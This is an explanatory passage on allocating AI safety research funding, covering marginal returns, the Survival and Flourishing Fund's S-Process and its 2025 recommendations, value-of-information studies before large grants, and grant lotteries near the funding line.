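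A ranked list says which area comes first but not how much it should get. The first few million dollars might pay for an obvious experiment that nobody has tried, while later money pays for less promising work. The funder therefore needs to know what each further sum would achieve. In the next invented case, the funder again has $20 million and can give it out in steps of $5 million:

| Harm averted by the | First $5 million | Second | Third | Fourth |
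|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI agents | 20 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| Protecting model weights | 15 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Forecasting new abilities | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Giving everything to the top area averts 43 units. The best plan is to fund the four most valuable steps, which avert 20, 15, 12 and 10 units, for a total of 57. Monitoring and protection each get $10 million. If the steps were very small, the funder would keep moving money between areas until the last dollar in each funded area achieved the same amount.

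Money from other funders changes the best plan. If someone else has already given $10 million to monitoring, the next step there is worth only 7. The best plan is then $15 million for protecting weights and $5 million for forecasting, with nothing more for monitoring, even though it topped the original ranking. A funder who used last year's list without checking what others had since funded could easily miss this.

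Gekker and colleagues account for existing work by dividing a project's cost-effectiveness score by the number of existing efforts plus one. The value of a new effort then falls at about the same rate as under the logarithmic returns that 80,000 Hours assumes. But the rule counts a two-person project and a large government program as one effort each, provided both are big enough to make substantial progress. The researchers also could not count confidential work, which they admit may lead to undercounting. If they found one effort on a project but missed three secret ones, the project's score would be 2.5 times too high.

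A laboratory that needs $10 million before it can do anything belongs on the list as a single $10 million item. If it were split into steps of $5 million, a funder who looked only one step ahead would never fund the first step.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes grant rounds mainly for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks its advisers directly how valuable further money would be. About $29 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025 was for work on AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

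SFF calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and an earlier announcement from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describe the main steps:

1. Each adviser, called a recommender, states how valuable further funding would be for each application. Economists call this a marginal utility function.
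2. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their functions.
3. The funder states how valuable it would be to let each recommender direct further money.
4. An algorithm takes turns among the recommenders, giving out money according to each one's own priorities.
5. The funder can make final adjustments, as Tallinn could in 2025.

Taking turns can keep several recommenders from all putting their money into the same favorite. Suppose two recommenders can each direct $200,000 in steps of $100,000, and judge each step by how much the applicant has already received:

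| Value of the | First $100,000 | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1, according to Ana | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Lab 2, according to Ana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Lab 1, according to Ben | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Lab 2, according to Ben | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If they chose separately, Ana would give $100,000 to each lab and Ben would give everything to lab 1, which would end up with $300,000. If they take turns, Ana first gives $100,000 to lab 1, and Ben adds another $100,000 there. Ana then gives $100,000 to lab 2, and Ben does the same because he values a second $100,000 for lab 2 more than a third for lab 1. Each lab gets $200,000, and both recommenders prefer this result.

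The method also reduces the problem of lenient experts. A recommender who doubles every value still has the same priorities, and the funder decides how much money each recommender directs. Recommenders only have to compare the next dollar given to a grant with a dollar spent elsewhere, not estimate how many units of harm the grant would avert. This comparison is easier to make, but it gives outsiders less to check.

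#### The 2025 round

Twelve recommenders took part in 2025. Six were on the main track, three on a track about fairness and three on a track about freedom, which seeks to prevent AI from concentrating authority. SFF also created a simulated recommender that used the average of everyone's functions, weighted to give each person equal influence. The recommendations for five organizations show how differently the groups spent their money:

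| | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 | $144,000 | $2,035,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |

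The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, got almost all its SFF money from the freedom track. SecureDNA, which screens orders for dangerous DNA, got nearly all of its money from the main track. Each might have received less if SFF had first averaged the recommenders' opinions. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, instead got most of its money from the simulated average. The process can fund both projects that a few people strongly support and those that many people moderately support. The figures don't show what averaging alone would have done, because the simulated recommender may have given nothing to organizations that already had enough.

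The tracks did not work as separate budgets. SFF had estimated $2 million to $4 million for the freedom track, but that track's recommenders directed $13.99 million. Applications flagged only for freedom received $1.11 million, because recommenders often chose applications from outside their own track. The final total greatly exceeded the $10 million to $20 million estimated for the whole round.

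About $9.7 million of the total was pledged to match donations from other people. The algorithm favored applicants who accepted such pledges, because it counted the outside donations that the pledges would require. Counting those donations makes sense if the donors would otherwise have spent the money on something less useful, but the matching adds little if they would have given it to equally good research anyway.

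SFF also estimated how it would have spent a larger budget. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), it simulated adding $5 million and then $15 million:

| | From an extra $5 million | From an extra $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics | $780,000 | $950,000 |
| METR | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |

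SecureBio would have received more than METR from the first $5 million, but METR would have received almost six times as much as SecureBio from the next $10 million. Which organization looks like the better choice for extra money therefore depends on the amount, and a single ranking can't show that. Part of the change may come from the simulation, because Tallinn stated his preferences among recommenders only for the first $5 million, and SFF extrapolated from them to divide the other $10 million among the recommenders.

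For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across the three tracks and three new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. It planned to announce the main results in September and the others by the end of November.

### A small study before a large grant

When a project's value is very uncertain, a funder can pay to learn more before deciding whether to fund it. The value of information is how much learning it would improve the funder's decision on average. This depends on whether the information could change the decision.

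Suppose a $10 million project has a 40% chance of working. It would avert 100 units if it works and nothing if it fails, so on average it averts 4 units per $1 million. The funder's best alternative averts 4.5 for certain. The ratio rule rejects the project, but a $1 million study could test whether it is likely to work. With $11 million to spend, the average results are:

| | Harm averted |
|---|---|
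| No study, all the money in the alternative | 49.5 units |
| A study that is always right | 67.0 units |
| A study that is right 80% of the time | 57.2 units |
| A study that is right 60% of the time | 47.4 units |

The first figure is 11 × 4.5. With a study that is always right, the funder has a 40% chance of averting 100 units and a 60% chance of spending the remaining $10 million on the alternative, which averts 45 units. The average is 67 units. The least accurate study does more harm than good because its results are wrong too often to justify the $1 million.

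Studies are most useful for projects near the funding line. If this project had a 95% chance of working, a funder would probably pay for it whatever a small study found. The study also takes time, and a long delay could cancel the gain. If waiting a year reduced the benefit of both options by a tenth, the always-right study would still average about 60 units.

The study can be another round of ratings rather than an experiment. If only three experts have rated an item, asking ten more may cost very little and might matter more than a careful calculation with the original three ratings. A funder can also pay for a project in stages and agree in advance which result would end it.

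SFF gives out small amounts early, but mostly for other reasons. Its Speculation Grants usually arrive within a month of approval, whereas a full round takes six to eight months. SecureDNA received $80,000 this way before the $1.5 million recommendation. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, largely because the grant guarantees a place in the round. The grant is therefore a screening step, and most recipients would have had little time to produce research before the recommenders began work. In 2025, some early grants exceeded what the recommenders later thought justified, by a total of $590,000.

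### Drawing lots near the funding line

If a funder can't learn more at a reasonable cost, it could fund the clearly strong projects, reject the clearly weak ones, and choose among the rest by lottery. The argument for a lottery is that a small difference in score is weak evidence of which project is better. Suppose a panel's average ratings have a reliability of 0.5, and the true values and errors are both normally distributed. If two projects' scores differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the higher-scoring project is better only about 56% of the time. If they differ by two standard deviations, it is better about 92% of the time, so a lottery between those two would discard useful information.

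Several research funders already use lotteries to choose projects. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses one for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. Reviewers decide which applications are suitable, and the council picks among those at random. The British Academy draws lots among applications for small grants that meet its quality standard. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when its reviewers can't separate applications close to the funding line.

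Applicants seem fairly willing to accept a lottery. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed people who had applied for the New Zealand grants. Among the 126 who replied, 63% thought a lottery was acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. For other kinds of grant, 40% were in favor and 37% against. Only 39% of those invited replied, and previous winners were more favorable, so the results may overstate support. Most applicants also said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, which weakens the claim that lotteries save researchers time. The survey can't show whether the lottery chose better research.

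The main objection to a lottery is that any informative score does better than chance. If the higher-scoring project is the better one 56% of the time, choosing it is slightly better than tossing a coin. A lottery therefore needs some other benefit to justify the loss. It can save reviewers from arguing over tiny differences, and it prevents them from settling close cases in favor of their friends or their own field. It also shows rejected applicants that the decision was close.

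A lottery also lets the funder learn from the results. Funders usually can't tell from grant records what a grant achieved, because the funded projects already looked better than the rejected ones. The winners and losers of a lottery should be similar at the start, so later differences are more likely to come from the money. The funder could also check whether higher-scoring winners did better than lower-scoring ones. But one round would give weak evidence. With 20 winners and 20 losers, even success rates of 50% and 20% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

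There is more reason to be careful about drawing lots in AI safety. Two medical proposals with similar scores may differ little in value, but two AI safety projects with the same ratings could differ a hundredfold, because each point on the scale covers a wide range. Drawing lots between them could mean funding a much less valuable project when a short study would show which is better. Much less would be lost if the projects were similar, such as twenty applications to test the same kind of model for the same danger.

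If the funder puts the projects in random order and pays for each one that still fits the budget, expensive projects will lose more often than cheap ones. The funder can avoid this by holding a separate lottery for each group of projects with similar costs, and can use benefit per dollar to decide how much money each group gets.
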